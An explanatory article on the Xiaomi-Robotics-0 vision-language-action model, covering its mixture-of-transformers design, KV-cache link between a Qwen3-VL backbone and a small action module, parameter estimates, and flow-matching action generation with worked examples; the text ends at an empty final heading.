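# The Mixture-of-Transformers architecture of Xiaomi-Robotics-0

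## What a robot-control model must do, and what Xiaomi released

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is an open robot-control model that Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, released on 12 February 2026. It takes in camera images, a written instruction and the robot's readings of its own joints, and it outputs a short sequence of movement commands for the robot's arms. Researchers call a model with these inputs and outputs a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has 4.7 billion parameters split between two neural networks, one for images and text and one for movement, in an arrangement called a mixture-of-transformers.

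### Folding a towel

*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Cai, Guo, He et al., 2026), Xiaomi's technical report, describes tests of a real robot on two tasks, one of which is folding towels. The robot has two arms, each with six degrees of freedom (six independent ways to move) and a gripper. A camera on each wrist provides close-up views, and a third camera captures the whole scene. Someone gives the robot an instruction, such as "Please fold the towel" (an example from the technology site Gizmochina). The robot must then pick a towel out of a tray, flatten it, fold it in half twice and put it down in a staging area.

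The instruction leaves out nearly everything that makes the task hard. Towels wrinkle, their corners get hidden in the folds, and they land differently each time. On its project page, Xiaomi (2026) describes the robot flinging a towel with one hand to expose a hidden corner, and putting one back when it has pulled out two. A fixed list of arm positions can't do this, because the movements have to depend on what the cameras show.

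The robot also needs 30 commands for each second of motion in these experiments. If each command holds one number for every degree of freedom and one for each gripper, that is 14 numbers per command and 420 per second throughout the fold.

### Parameters, tokens and attention

A neural network is a long calculation, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, a computer runs the calculation on an example, measures how far the result is from the right answer, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, and the parameters stay fixed once training ends. At two bytes each, 4.7 billion parameters take up about 9.4 gigabytes.

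A checkpoint is a file of a model's parameter values, saved at some point in training. Two checkpoints can have the same structure and run on the same code but behave quite differently because their parameter values differ.

Both networks in Xiaomi-Robotics-0 are transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer works on tokens, which are small pieces of input such as a word, part of a word, or a patch of an image. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. "Fold the towel" is only a handful of tokens, while a single camera image is often hundreds.

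The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network processes each token separately. The output of one layer is the input of the next.

Attention needs a closer look, because it is also how Xiaomi joined its two networks. For each token, the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query determines which other tokens this token will draw on. The key determines how strongly the token matches other tokens' queries, and the value is the information that it contributes when there is a match. To update a token, the layer compares its query *q* with the key *k* of every token within reach, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values *v*:

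$$\text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key, and the dot means: multiply matching entries and add up the results.

Suppose the token for "towel" has the query (2, 0), an image patch showing cloth has the key (2, 0), and a patch showing bare table has the key (0, 2). The query's dot products with the two keys are 4 and 0. Dividing by √2 gives about 2.83 and 0, whose exponentials are about 16.9 and 1. The cloth patch therefore gets 94% of the weight and the table patch 6%, so the updated "towel" token carries mostly information about the cloth. Real layers use much longer vectors and run many such comparisons in parallel, and the learned patterns are seldom this neat.

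A token's key and value don't depend on the query, so the computer can calculate them once and store them in the KV cache. When a chatbot writes an answer word by word, it calculates a new query for each word but reuses the stored keys and values of everything before it. Xiaomi also uses the cache to give the network that generates movement the keys and values that the other network computed from the images and the instruction.

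### What a vision-language model brings and what it lacks

That other network is a vision-language model (VLM), a transformer trained on images and text that answers in text. Xiaomi started with Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the name, "VL" stands for vision-language, "4B" for roughly four billion parameters, and "Instruct" for training to follow instructions.

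The main reason to start from a VLM is data. Xiaomi's staff recorded 400 hours of towel folding by steering the robot remotely, but those recordings contain little about cups, drawers or the many ways people phrase a request. A VLM already has broad knowledge of objects and language, learned from far more varied material.

Its knowledge has limits, though, some of which Cai and colleagues measured. Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct scored 89.7 on POPE, a set of 9,000 questions about whether a given object appears in a picture. It scored 40.0 on ERQA, a set of 400 questions that require reasoning about physical situations. Scores from different tests aren't directly comparable, but the ERQA score indicates frequent errors in the kind of reasoning a robot needs before it moves its arms.

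A bigger obstacle is that a VLM outputs text, while motors require numerical commands. Several earlier VLAs get around this by having the VLM output movements as special tokens, each representing a small range of positions. Cai and colleagues object that rounding movements to a fixed set of tokens loses precision. Speed is also a problem, because a VLM normally produces tokens one at a time. At one token per number, the towel robot would need 420 tokens every second.

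Speed remains a problem even without text. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 takes 80 milliseconds for one full computation on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, but the robot needs a new command every 33 milliseconds.

The usual remedy is to predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the model outputs all at once. T stands for the number of timesteps in a chunk. Xiaomi set T to 30 on the real robot, which is one second of motion, and to 10 or 4 in its simulation tests. Long chunks give the model more time to compute, but a robot that carried out all 30 movements would be relying on images a second old by the end, so it could not react if a towel slipped during that second.

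The model also takes the proprioceptive state as input, which consists of sensor readings from the robot's joints and grippers. Cameras show roughly where an arm is, and their view is often blocked. Joint sensors measure the arm's position directly, and the next movement has to start from that position.

### The release

Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, announced the model on the social network Weibo on 12 February, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Robotics Open-Sources VLA Model Xiaomi-Robotics-0*. Xiaomi published the code on GitHub and the checkpoints on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

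The code Xiaomi published in February was for inference, which means running a finished model. Xiaomi released the full code for post-training, the phase that adapts the model to one robot or task, on 27 April 2026. In the ten weeks between, an outside laboratory could run Xiaomi's checkpoints but would have had to write its own training code to get the model working on its own robot.

Xiaomi's Hugging Face page lists six checkpoints of the model. One is the general model after pre-training, the first training phase. Xiaomi trained the other five further for particular simulation benchmarks, which are standard sets of virtual tasks that researchers use to compare models.

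| Checkpoint (each name begins "Xiaomi-Robotics-0-") | Training data | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain | Recordings from many robots, plus images with text | Starting point for adapting the model |
| LIBERO | Successful demonstrations from all four LIBERO task sets | Tasks for a simulated arm |
| Calvin-ABC_D | Simulated environments A, B and C | Tests in environment D, which is new to the model |
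| Calvin-ABCD_D | Simulated environments A, B, C and D | Tests in environment D, which is familiar |
| SimplerEnv-Google-Robot | Fractal, a set of recordings from real Google robots | Simulated versions of real scenes |
| SimplerEnv-WidowX | Bridge, a set of recordings from real WidowX arms | Simulated versions of real scenes |

Xiaomi pre-trained the model on about 200 million timesteps of robot recordings and more than 80 million samples of images with text. A timestep is one instant in a recording, so a one-minute towel fold recorded at 30 timesteps a second contains 1,800 of them. Notebookcheck's *Xiaomi announces its first open source robot model to help robots move* describes the timesteps as "200 million distinct robot movements", which makes the data sound more varied than they are.

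None of the six checkpoints is for either real-robot task (folding towels, or taking Lego structures apart and sorting the bricks), and the page lists no public datasets. Anyone who wants to reproduce the towel folding has to record demonstrations and post-train the model on them, so Xiaomi's strongest real-world evidence is the hardest part of its work for others to check.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-0-Pretrain*, a catalogue page from the vendor Mixpeek, lists the pre-trained checkpoint under the Apache 2.0 licence. This licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially, as long as they keep the notices and mark the files they changed.

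Xiaomi open-sourced a successor to Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on 5 August 2026, as TechNode reported in *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

### The "brain" and the "cerebellum"

Much of the launch coverage used anatomical terms. GizChina's *From smartphones to robots* compares the architecture to the brain working with the cerebellum, the region at the back of the head that coordinates movement. Gizmochina and Notebookcheck also describe a "brain" and a separate part for movement. Xiaomi's project page doesn't use the words "brain" or "cerebellum".

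The "brain" is the VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct. The "cerebellum" is a 16-layer diffusion transformer, which turns random noise into an output over several refinement steps. Gizmochina reports that Xiaomi calls this part the "Action Expert". "Action module" is a plainer name that also fits the equivalent part of other companies' models.

The labels "brain" and "cerebellum" are handy, but the model doesn't separate planning from movement as they suggest. The VLM passes the action module keys and values, not a written plan. It must also process fresh images before the action module can produce each new chunk. Xiaomi's team trained the VLM itself to predict robot movements before they began training the action module.

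### From camera image to motor command

For the towel robot, one round of computation goes like this:

1. The three cameras supply an image each. Software matches the images with the joint readings closest to them in time, on a clock that ticks 30 times a second.
2. The VLM converts the images and "Please fold the towel" into tokens and passes them through its layers.
3. The computer stores the resulting keys and values in the KV cache.
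4. A small network encodes the proprioceptive state as a token for the action module.
5. The action module starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk of 30 movements by a method called flow matching, drawing on the KV cache and the state token as it goes.
6. The robot takes movements from the chunk in order and sends one to its motors every thirtieth of a second.

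## Dividing 4.7 billion parameters between two transformers

The name mixture-of-transformers comes from work on models that handle text, images and speech together. In the ordinary design, every token goes through the same weights, whether it represents a word or a patch of an image. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Transformers*, found that text, image and speech tokens formed separate clusters inside one such model, although nothing in its structure treated them differently. Training on one modality, or kind of data, also tended to conflict with training on another. So they gave each modality its own copy of nearly all the weights and let the modalities mix only in attention.

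Xiaomi kept that basic idea but changed much else, and the evidence for the original design covers only part of what Xiaomi built.

### One layer and four tokens

A transformer layer holds several sets of weights. Three matrices turn a token's vector into its query, key and value, and a fourth transforms the result of the attention step. Then comes the feed-forward network, the small network that processes each token separately. There are also normalisation steps, which rescale a vector so that its numbers stay in a workable range. Liang and colleagues' design has one set of all of these per modality. For a token $x_i$ of modality $m_i$, the layer computes:

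$$q_i = x_i W_Q^{m_i}, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K^{m_i}, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V^{m_i}$$

$$a_i = \Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O^{m_i}$$

$$h_i = x_i + \text{Norm}_{\text{attn}}^{m_i}(a_i), \qquad y_i = h_i + \text{Norm}_{\text{ffn}}^{m_i}\big(\text{FFN}^{m_i}(h_i)\big)$$

Every superscript $m_i$ marks weights that belong to one modality. The attention weights $w_{ij}$ have no superscript. They come from the softmax formula given earlier, which turns comparisons into weights that add up to one, and *j* runs over all tokens of all modalities. The output $y_i$ goes to the next layer.

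Suppose an input has four tokens: an image patch of cloth, a patch of bare table, and the words "fold" and "towel". To keep the arithmetic short, each token's vector is a single number, 1 for the cloth patch and "towel" and 0 for the other two.

1. The computer sorts the tokens into an image group and a text group.
2. It multiplies each group by that group's own matrices. Suppose the key weight is 1 for images and 0.5 for text. The cloth patch then has the key 1 and "towel" has the key 0.5, though both started out as 1. With value weights of 3 for images and 1 for text, their values are 3 and 1. The table patch and "fold" have keys and values of 0.
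3. It puts the tokens back in order and runs attention over all four. If the text query weight is 2, "towel" has the query 2, and its products with the four keys are 2, 0, 0 and 1. The softmax turns these into weights of about 61%, 8%, 8% and 22%. The weighted sum of the values is about 2.1.
4. It separates the groups again. The result for "towel" goes through the text versions of the output matrix, the normalisation and the feed-forward network, while the two patches go through the image versions.

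"Towel" has taken most of its new information from a picture, even though no matrix in the layer handles both words and pictures.

A mixture-of-experts, which many large language models use, also sends different tokens through different weights. Each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small trained router that assigns each token to one of them. The router learns at the same time as the experts and can end up sending most tokens to a few of them, so developers add balancing methods to prevent this. A mixture-of-transformers needs no router because a token's modality determines which weights process it. In Xiaomi's model, a movement token always goes to the action module.

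### What the separate weights saved

Liang and colleagues measured the benefit in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications in a calculation. Each token still uses only one set of weights, so a training step takes as many FLOPs as in a dense model, where all tokens share a single set. The architecture can therefore save FLOPs only by needing fewer training steps.

The main test compared dense and mixture-of-transformers models with 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch to predict text and image tokens one after another. The dense model trained for 120,000 steps. The mixture-of-transformers reached comparable or lower error on held-out text and images with 55.8% of the steps and FLOPs. Most of the gain was in images. On Amazon's cloud servers, it matched the dense model's image performance in 47.2% of the dense model's training time and its text performance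 in 75.6%.

A mixture-of-experts with four experts did about as well on text, but at 7 billion parameters it had lost its advantage on images. This comparison is less reliable than the one with the dense model, because Liang and colleagues chose a routing method that uses information from later tokens, which a model wouldn't have when writing text one token at a time. They acknowledge that this could distort the result in either direction.

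Another experiment is closer to Xiaomi's use. A 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-transformers learned text by predicting the next token and images by removing noise, and it matched the dense model's image results with about a third of the FLOPs. Xiaomi's model also pairs a network that predicts text with one that starts from noise, so one model with separate weights can evidently combine two such different training goals.

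These savings all apply to training. The finished model does as much arithmetic per token as the dense one, so the 55.8% saving does not make a robot respond faster. The model also takes up more memory, because "7 billion" counts only the weights active for a given token.

### From one pass through the VLM to a chunk of movements

For the towel robot, Xiaomi's version works as follows.

Qwen3-VL processes images with a vision encoder before passing them to its language model. In the 4B version, this encoder has about 300 million parameters, according to the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). It cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small connecting network then compresses each two-by-two block of patches into one token. A 640-by-480-pixel image would therefore become 300 tokens, and three cameras at that resolution would supply 900.

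The VLM processes image and instruction tokens together in one pass through the language model's 36 layers, which apply the same weights to both. Each layer stores its keys and values in the KV cache.

The action module gets its own short input, which consists of one token for the proprioceptive state, one for each movement in the chunk, and a learned token called an attention sink. With T = 30, that makes 32 tokens. Cai and colleagues added the sink to steady the attention weights during training. Softmax weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no other token is relevant, and the sink is a harmless place for it.

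The action module has 16 layers and uses the cached keys and values from the VLM's last 16 layers (21 to 36). It runs through its layers five times to turn noise into movements, using the same cache each time.

The VLM never processes the movement tokens. If a camera image changes halfway through the five rounds, the chunk won't reflect it, because the cache was computed before the first round.

Qwen's vision encoder has 24 layers. The language model receives the encoder's final output, and features from three different depths of the encoder also go directly into the language model's first three layers, to preserve both fine and coarse visual information. Xiaomi's action module doesn't read those early layers, so it can only use a visual detail, such as the edge of a towel, if that information is still present at layer 21 of the language model.

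### How large each part is

Xiaomi gives only the total of 4.7 billion parameters, so the size of the action module has to be worked out by subtraction. *World-to-Wrist* (2026), a paper on another robot model built on Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, puts the VLM at about 4.44 billion parameters. That leaves about 0.26 billion for the action module, or 5% to 6% of the total.

| Part | Layers | Width (numbers per token) | Parameters |
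|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 24 | 1,024 | About 0.3 billion |
| Language model and connecting networks | 36 | 2,560 | About 4.1 billion, by subtraction |
| Action module | 16 | Not stated; probably 1,024 | About 0.26 billion, an estimate |

The 4.7 billion total is rounded and could be anywhere from 4.65 to 4.75 billion, so the action module could have between about 0.21 and 0.31 billion parameters.

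We can check this against Xiaomi's next model. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) lists a version with a VLM of the same size and an action module of 36 layers, each 1,024 wide, with 604 million parameters in total, or 16.8 million per layer. A smaller version has 28 layers of the same width and 470 million parameters, also 16.8 million per layer. Sixteen such layers would have 268 million parameters, almost exactly the gap left by the subtraction. Xiaomi therefore probably used the same width in Xiaomi-Robotics-0, though wider layers with smaller feed-forward networks could give the same total.

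Layer count alone is a poor guide to size. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a robot model built on the newer Qwen3.5. Its action module has 16 layers, like Xiaomi's, but about 1.15 billion parameters, more than four times as many.

Computation is divided even more unevenly than parameters. As a rule of thumb, a transformer performs two operations per parameter for each token. Qwen's language model therefore needs about 8 trillion operations to process 1,000 tokens of images and text, while the action module, which processes 32 tokens five times, needs around 0.08 trillion. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 uses only about 1% of its computation to work out how to move, and the rest to process camera images and the instruction.

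### What passes through the cache

The amount of information that the action module can read from the VLM follows from Qwen's configuration. Its language model runs 32 attention comparisons in parallel in each layer. These are its "heads". To save memory, groups of four heads share one set of keys and values, so there are only 8 key-value heads. Each key and each value has 128 entries, according to *VLAFlow* (2026), which describes a training framework built on the same VLM. For each token, the last 16 layers therefore hold

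$$2 \times 8 \times 128 \times 16 = 32{,}768 \text{ numbers,}$$

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. At two bytes per number, this is 64 kilobytes per token, or about 66 megabytes for 1,000 tokens. The cache of all 36 layers would take about 147 megabytes. Both are tiny next to the 9.4 gigabytes of the model's parameters, so memory can hardly have been the reason for reading 16 layers instead of 36.

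The VLM's final output is 2,560 numbers per token. The cache gives the action module nearly 13 times as many, taken from 16 of the VLM's layers. Much of this information will overlap, since each layer builds on the one before, but a detail that matters for gripping cloth could still be available from an earlier layer if it fades in the last few.

### How the layers join

Cai and colleagues don't say which VLM layer each layer of the action module reads. Since there are 16 action layers and 16 VLM layers for them to read, the obvious arrangement is to pair them in order, so that the first action layer reads VLM layer 21 and the last reads layer 36.

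They also don't spell out how an action token divides its attention between the cache and the other action tokens. In one common method, the layer joins the cached keys to the action module's own and runs a single softmax over both:

$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\,[K_{\text{VLM}};\,K_{\text{action}}]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_{\text{VLM}};\,V_{\text{action}}]$$

The semicolon means that one list follows the other. The alternative is cross-attention, in which a separate attention step covers only the VLM's tokens.

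Using a single softmax, rather than a separate attention step for the cached image and instruction tokens, affects what the action module can ignore. Suppose the exponentials add up to 1 for the cached tokens and 3 for the action tokens. With a single softmax, the images and instruction get 25% of the weight, and neighbouring movements get 75%. In a separate step, the images and instruction would get 100% of that step's weight, however poorly they matched. A single softmax lets the network shift its attention between the scene and the actions it is still generating, but the scene can also end up with too little weight. Preventing that is one of the harder parts of making the robot move continuously.

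Xiaomi-Robotics-0 probably uses the single softmax. Cai and colleagues describe an action token in the continuous-motion version of the model as attending to the cached image and text tokens, the sink, the state and nearby movements, all in one list. Liang and colleagues' original design also uses a single softmax, and other developers have built the same arrangement around Qwen3-VL. The code of OpenTau, an open software library for robot models, compares the action module's queries with a joined list of cached and new keys.

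The two parts can share a single softmax even though they have different widths. The VLM's tokens are 2,560 numbers wide, but the keys in the cache have only 128 entries per head. The action module's matrices only have to produce queries and keys of that length, whatever the module's own width. *VLAFlow* uses a module that is 1,280 wide and matches the number and length of its key-value heads to Qwen's so that the two lists can be joined.

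### Where Xiaomi left the original design, and why

| | Original mixture-of-transformers | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for | Text, images and speech | Movements; images and text share a set |
| Depth | The same for all modalities | 36 layers in the VLM's language model, 16 in the action module |
| Flow of information | Between modalities in both directions | From the VLM to the action module only |
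| Pre-training | All weights together, from scratch | An existing VLM first, then the action module while the VLM stays fixed |

Cai and colleagues give a clear reason for only one of these. They write that they used 16 layers, and the cache of the last 16 VLM layers, to reduce latency, the delay before the model delivers a chunk.

The action module's depth affects speed even though the module accounts for only about 1% of the arithmetic, because layers have to run one after another and a graphics card can't use its full power on 32 tokens at a time. Five passes through 16 layers require 80 layer computations in sequence, whereas 36 layers would require 180.

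Latency doesn't explain why Xiaomi chose the *last* 16 layers, though. Reading them requires running nearly the whole VLM, whereas reading the first 16 would let the computer skip the remaining 20 and save far more time. Xiaomi evidently accepted the extra delay in exchange for something else, most likely better information, but it doesn't say so.

Waiting for the later layers might help because of how Qwen's language model processes its input. Each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, and Cai and colleagues list the images before the instruction. If the model receives them in that order, an image patch has the same keys and values whether the instruction is to fold the towel or to put it back. Only the instruction tokens can combine information from both. By layer 21 they have had 20 layers to draw on the images, so the later layers should contain more information about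 which towel the instruction refers to. Cai and colleagues don't report a comparison of early and late layers, so this is a guess.

The one-way flow saves computation, an advantage Xiaomi doesn't mention. If the VLM's tokens could draw on the unfinished movements, their keys and values would change in every round, and the computer would have to run the VLM five times for each chunk instead of once, raising the arithmetic from about 8 trillion operations to 40 trillion. The drawback is that the action module has to work from a cache that is already complete, so the VLM can't adjust what it extracts from the images to the movement that is taking shape. For example, it can't extract more detail about the left corner of the towel when the left arm starts to reach for it.

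The obvious explanation for sharing weights between images and text is that Qwen3-VL already does. Splitting the weights would have meant retraining a model that Alibaba had trained on more than two trillion tokens. But Liang and colleagues found that images gained more than text from separate weights, and Xiaomi's model doesn't separate the two, so their result is a weak argument for its design. It supports the general idea that different kinds of data benefit from different weights, but doesn't show whether that includes robot movements.

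Keeping the VLM fixed while the action module trains is more a training choice than a structural one. It suits the one-way flow because the VLM's cache for a given input stays the same while the action module learns to use it.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* revises some of these choices. Its action module has as many layers as the VLM, and the two parts train together. The speed now comes from making the action module narrow, with layers 1,024 wide against the VLM's 2,560. The action module still receives information from the VLM through a one-way link, the cache. During training, the VLM now also predicts movements, and the action module performed worse when it could read the tokens involved in those predictions. The developers suspect that it was copying the VLM's answer instead of using the images and the instruction, so they blocked access to those tokens. This problem can't arise in Xiaomi-Robotics-0,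 because the VLM's input contains only images and text by the time the action module starts training.

Xiaomi changed the depth, the training method and the data at once in the newer model, moving to more than 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, so the newer model does not show that 16 layers were too few. When Xiaomi compared three sizes of the new model on the same data, the larger ones predicted movements more accurately, but adding data made a bigger difference.

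## Generating movements from noise

The action module starts each chunk by drawing every number in it, about 420 for the towel robot, independently from a bell curve centred on zero. It then corrects all the numbers together, five times, and the robot carries out the result. Flow matching is the training method that makes these corrections end in a sensible movement.

### From the sink to the last movement

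In *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, the module's input starts with the attention sink, followed by the proprioceptive state and then the noisy movements from first to last. The state and the movements are short lists of numbers, so small networks expand each list into a token as wide as the module's layers. The sink needs no such network because it is a learned vector that stays the same for every image and task.

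The order matters because the module uses causal attention, in which a token can attend only to itself, the tokens before it and the VLM's cache. Movement 10 can attend to movements 1 to 9 but not to movement 11, so each movement continues from the ones that precede it in time. The sink has to come first so that every other token can put spare attention weight on it.

Repeating the calculation five times doesn't loosen this restriction. If movement 25 closes the gripper, movement 5 can't adjust to it, so any preparation for the grasp has to come from the images, the instruction and the state. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence whose flow-matching recipe Xiaomi largely follows. In that model, each movement in a chunk draws on both earlier and later ones. Xiaomi chose causal attention to reflect the order of the movements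 in time, and changes the attention pattern again for continuous motion.

The module also has to know how noisy its input is. A value of 0.1 needs a large correction if it is still mostly random, and perhaps none if it is nearly finished. The number τ (tau) measures progress, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished movement. Xiaomi supplies it through adaptive normalisation. Ordinary normalisation rescales a token's vector *x* using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its entries, then applies a fixed scale and shift. In the adaptive version, a small network calculates the scale *g* and the shift *b* from τ:

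$$\text{adaLN}(x, \tau) = g(\tau) \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + b(\tau)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. One set of weights can therefore behave differently at each step. For example, a layer could scale down the entries that describe neighbouring movements while those movements are still mostly noise, and scale the entries up later. The main π0 model uses τ only once, when a small network combines it with each noisy movement before the first layer.

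### Learning a direction

Each training example starts with a chunk *a* from a recording. The computer draws random noise ε of the same size, picks a value of τ, and mixes the two:

$$\tilde{a} = \tau a + (1 - \tau)\,\varepsilon$$

The module receives the mixture ã and τ, together with the state *s* and the VLM's cache for the images *o* and the instruction *l*. Its output *v* should match the direction from the noise to the recorded movement, which is *a* − ε. Training reduces the squared error:

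$$L = \big\| v(o, l, s, \tilde{a}, \tau) - (a - \varepsilon) \big\|^2$$

Suppose the recorded command is a single number, 0.3, and the noise is −0.5. The direction from the noise to the command is 0.3 − (−0.5) = 0.8. Each of five steps of size 0.2 adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the value goes from −0.5 to −0.34, −0.18, −0.02, 0.14 and 0.30.

Training doesn't follow this path from end to end. The computer picks one point on it, such as −0.18 at τ = 0.4, and checks how close the module's output is to 0.8. Only the finished model takes the steps in sequence, starting from fresh noise and applying

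$$\tilde{a}^{\,\tau + 0.2} = \tilde{a}^{\,\tau} + 0.2\, v(o, l, s, \tilde{a}^{\,\tau}, \tau)$$

This is Euler's method, the simplest way to follow a changing direction in finite steps. The π0 paper gives the target as ε − *a*, but that sign doesn't fit its update rule, which adds each step. Using that sign in the example would take the value from −0.5 to −1.3.

Xiaomi draws τ from a Beta distribution instead of evenly between 0 and 1. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* gives the formula for the successor model: draw *u* from Beta(1.5, 1) and set τ = 0.999(1 − *u*). About 28% of the draws fall in the noisiest fifth of the range and only 9% in the cleanest fifth. This method comes from π0, and Black and colleagues explain it by comparing robots with image generators. Many different pictures fit a short caption, so their average is fairly easy to predict. A robot's camera images narrow down the right movement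 much further, so predicting the average movement from pure noise is harder and needs more training.

Whether training on more noise helps can depend on the number of refinement steps. In *Let It Be Simple*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLA with an even spread of τ and then with a strong bias that put half the draws below 0.2. (With Xiaomi's distribution, half fall below about 0.37.) On LIBERO's long tasks, the bias raised the success rate with one refinement step from 70.2% to 85.2%, but lowered it with ten steps from 80.8% to 63.4%, because the model had too little training on the later part of the path.

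### An obstacle with two ways round

The straight path from −0.5 to 0.3 is the training target for one pair of noise and movement. The module can't recover that pair from the mixture alone. The value −0.18 at τ = 0.4 could also come from a recorded command of −0.3 and noise of −0.1, in which case the right direction would be −0.2 instead of 0.8. When several answers are possible, the output with the lowest squared error is their average, weighted by how likely each one is. As Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026), in *When One Step Is Enough*, write it, the ideal output is

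$$v^*(x, \tau) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,a - \varepsilon \mid \tilde{a} = x\,]$$

for a given set of images, instruction and state. This average changes along the way, so the path that the finished model follows can bend.

Plain regression trains a network to output a movement directly. With squared error, the network learns to output the average of the demonstrated movements, which can be a bad movement even when every demonstration is good. Suppose an arm has to get past an obstacle, and half the demonstrations pass on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). Always outputting +1 gives an error of 0 on half the demonstrations and 4 on the other half, or 2 on average. Outputting 0 gives an error of 1 every time, which is the lowest possible average, so the network learns to steer the arm into the obstacle.

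Flow matching averages directions too, but it does so again at each step. For this example the ideal output has an exact formula:

$$v^*(x, \tau) = \frac{\tanh\!\big(\tau x/(1-\tau)^2\big) - x}{1 - \tau}$$

The tanh term is the average side, between −1 and +1, of all the demonstrations that could have produced the value *x*. At τ = 0 the value is pure noise and contains no information about the side, so the term is zero and the first step heads for the middle. Later, a value to the right of centre is more likely to come from a right-hand demonstration, and the average tips that way. A perfectly trained module that starts from 0.5 would produce these values:

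| Number of steps | Value after each step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.33, 0.29, 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.34, 0.60, 1.00 |

Starting from a random draw of −0.5, five steps lead to −1, so the draw determines which side of the obstacle the arm passes. With one step, flow matching gives the same answer as regression, and the arm hits the obstacle. With two steps, the arm still ends up less than halfway to the safe route.

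### Whether real tasks look like this

The obstacle example is a standard argument for generating movements from noise, but the experimental support for it is weak. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow matching with regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same networks for both. Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that needed high precision, such as inserting a part. In Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the flow model always went to the same side when it started from a position with equally good routes on the left and right.

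In another test, averaging the movements from 64 noise draws reduced success only from 97% to 95% on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on the precise Tool-Hang task. If the draws led to different routes, averaging should have caused far more failures.

Pan and colleagues attribute flow matching's advantage to combining noise during training with several steps of computation, each with its own training target. A model with just two such steps performed about as well as flow matching, even though they didn't train it to reproduce the variety in the demonstrations. Variety may still play some part. When they replaced human demonstrations with ones from a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation, flow matching's lead over regression shrank from 20 percentage points to 8.

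Sujit and colleagues tested models on a simulated avoidance task with 24 valid routes, which is similar to the two-way obstacle. With one step, three of their models always took the same route but succeeded in at least 99.5% of attempts. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the successor to π0, used 8 different routes with one step and 19 with ten, at similar success rates. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 succeeded more often with one step than with five.

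So averaging made the robots' movements less varied but didn't make the robots crash. A likely reason is that real demonstrations are rarely split exactly in half, which is the worst case and the one used in the worked example. When the split is uneven, the average leans slightly to one side, and after a few movements the robot takes new images in which that side is clearly the better choice.

Chen and colleagues found that most changes to the starting noise in their flow models had little effect on the movement. The exceptions clustered around moments when the gripper opens or closes, where a small change in the noise could shift that action by up to two timesteps. For a robot handling towels, the noise may affect exactly when the fingers close more than which way round the arm goes.

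### What one more step costs

The VLM runs once per chunk, while the action module runs five times, once per step. If one run of the VLM takes *V* operations and one run of the action module takes *A*, a chunk takes *V* + 5*A* operations. Running all 4.7 billion parameters at every step would take 5(*V* + *A*).

Assuming, as before, 1,000 image and text tokens and two operations per parameter per token, the VLM's language model needs about 8.2 trillion operations, and one run of the action module needs about 0.017 trillion. The vision encoder, which the earlier estimate left out, adds about 2.4 trillion because it processes four image patches for every token it passes on. None of these figures includes the attention comparisons.

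$$V + 5A \approx 10.7 \text{ trillion}, \qquad 5(V + A) \approx 53 \text{ trillion}$$

The saving is about 42 trillion operations per chunk, or 80%. More image tokens would raise both totals but hardly change the percentage, because *A* is much smaller than *V*.

Most of this saving comes from the cache rather than from the separate small network. If the movement tokens went through the VLM's own language model and reused the stored keys and values, the total would be about 12 trillion operations, not much more than the 10.7 trillion with the small network.

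The action module's small size matters more for speed. At each step, a graphics card has to fetch every parameter it uses from memory, and an RTX 4090 reads roughly 1,000 gigabytes a second. Fetching the language model's 8.2 gigabytes five times would take about 41 milliseconds, while fetching the action module's half a gigabyte five times takes under 3.

Measurements on π0 show the same pattern. On an RTX 4090, Black and colleagues measured 46 milliseconds for processing three images and an instruction, and 27 milliseconds for ten runs of the 300-million-parameter action module. Processing the images and instruction again for each run would have brought the total to nearly half a second. The small module also saves computation in training. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Xiaomi runs the VLM once per example and trains the action module on four values of τ from the same cache.

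Adding steps still slows the model much more than lengthening the chunk does. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) found that going from 10 to 50 steps made the whole model 2.15 times slower, while making the chunk five times longer, from 50 to 250 movements, made it only 11% slower. The card can process the movements in a chunk at the same time, but it has to run the steps one after another.

### Five steps or one

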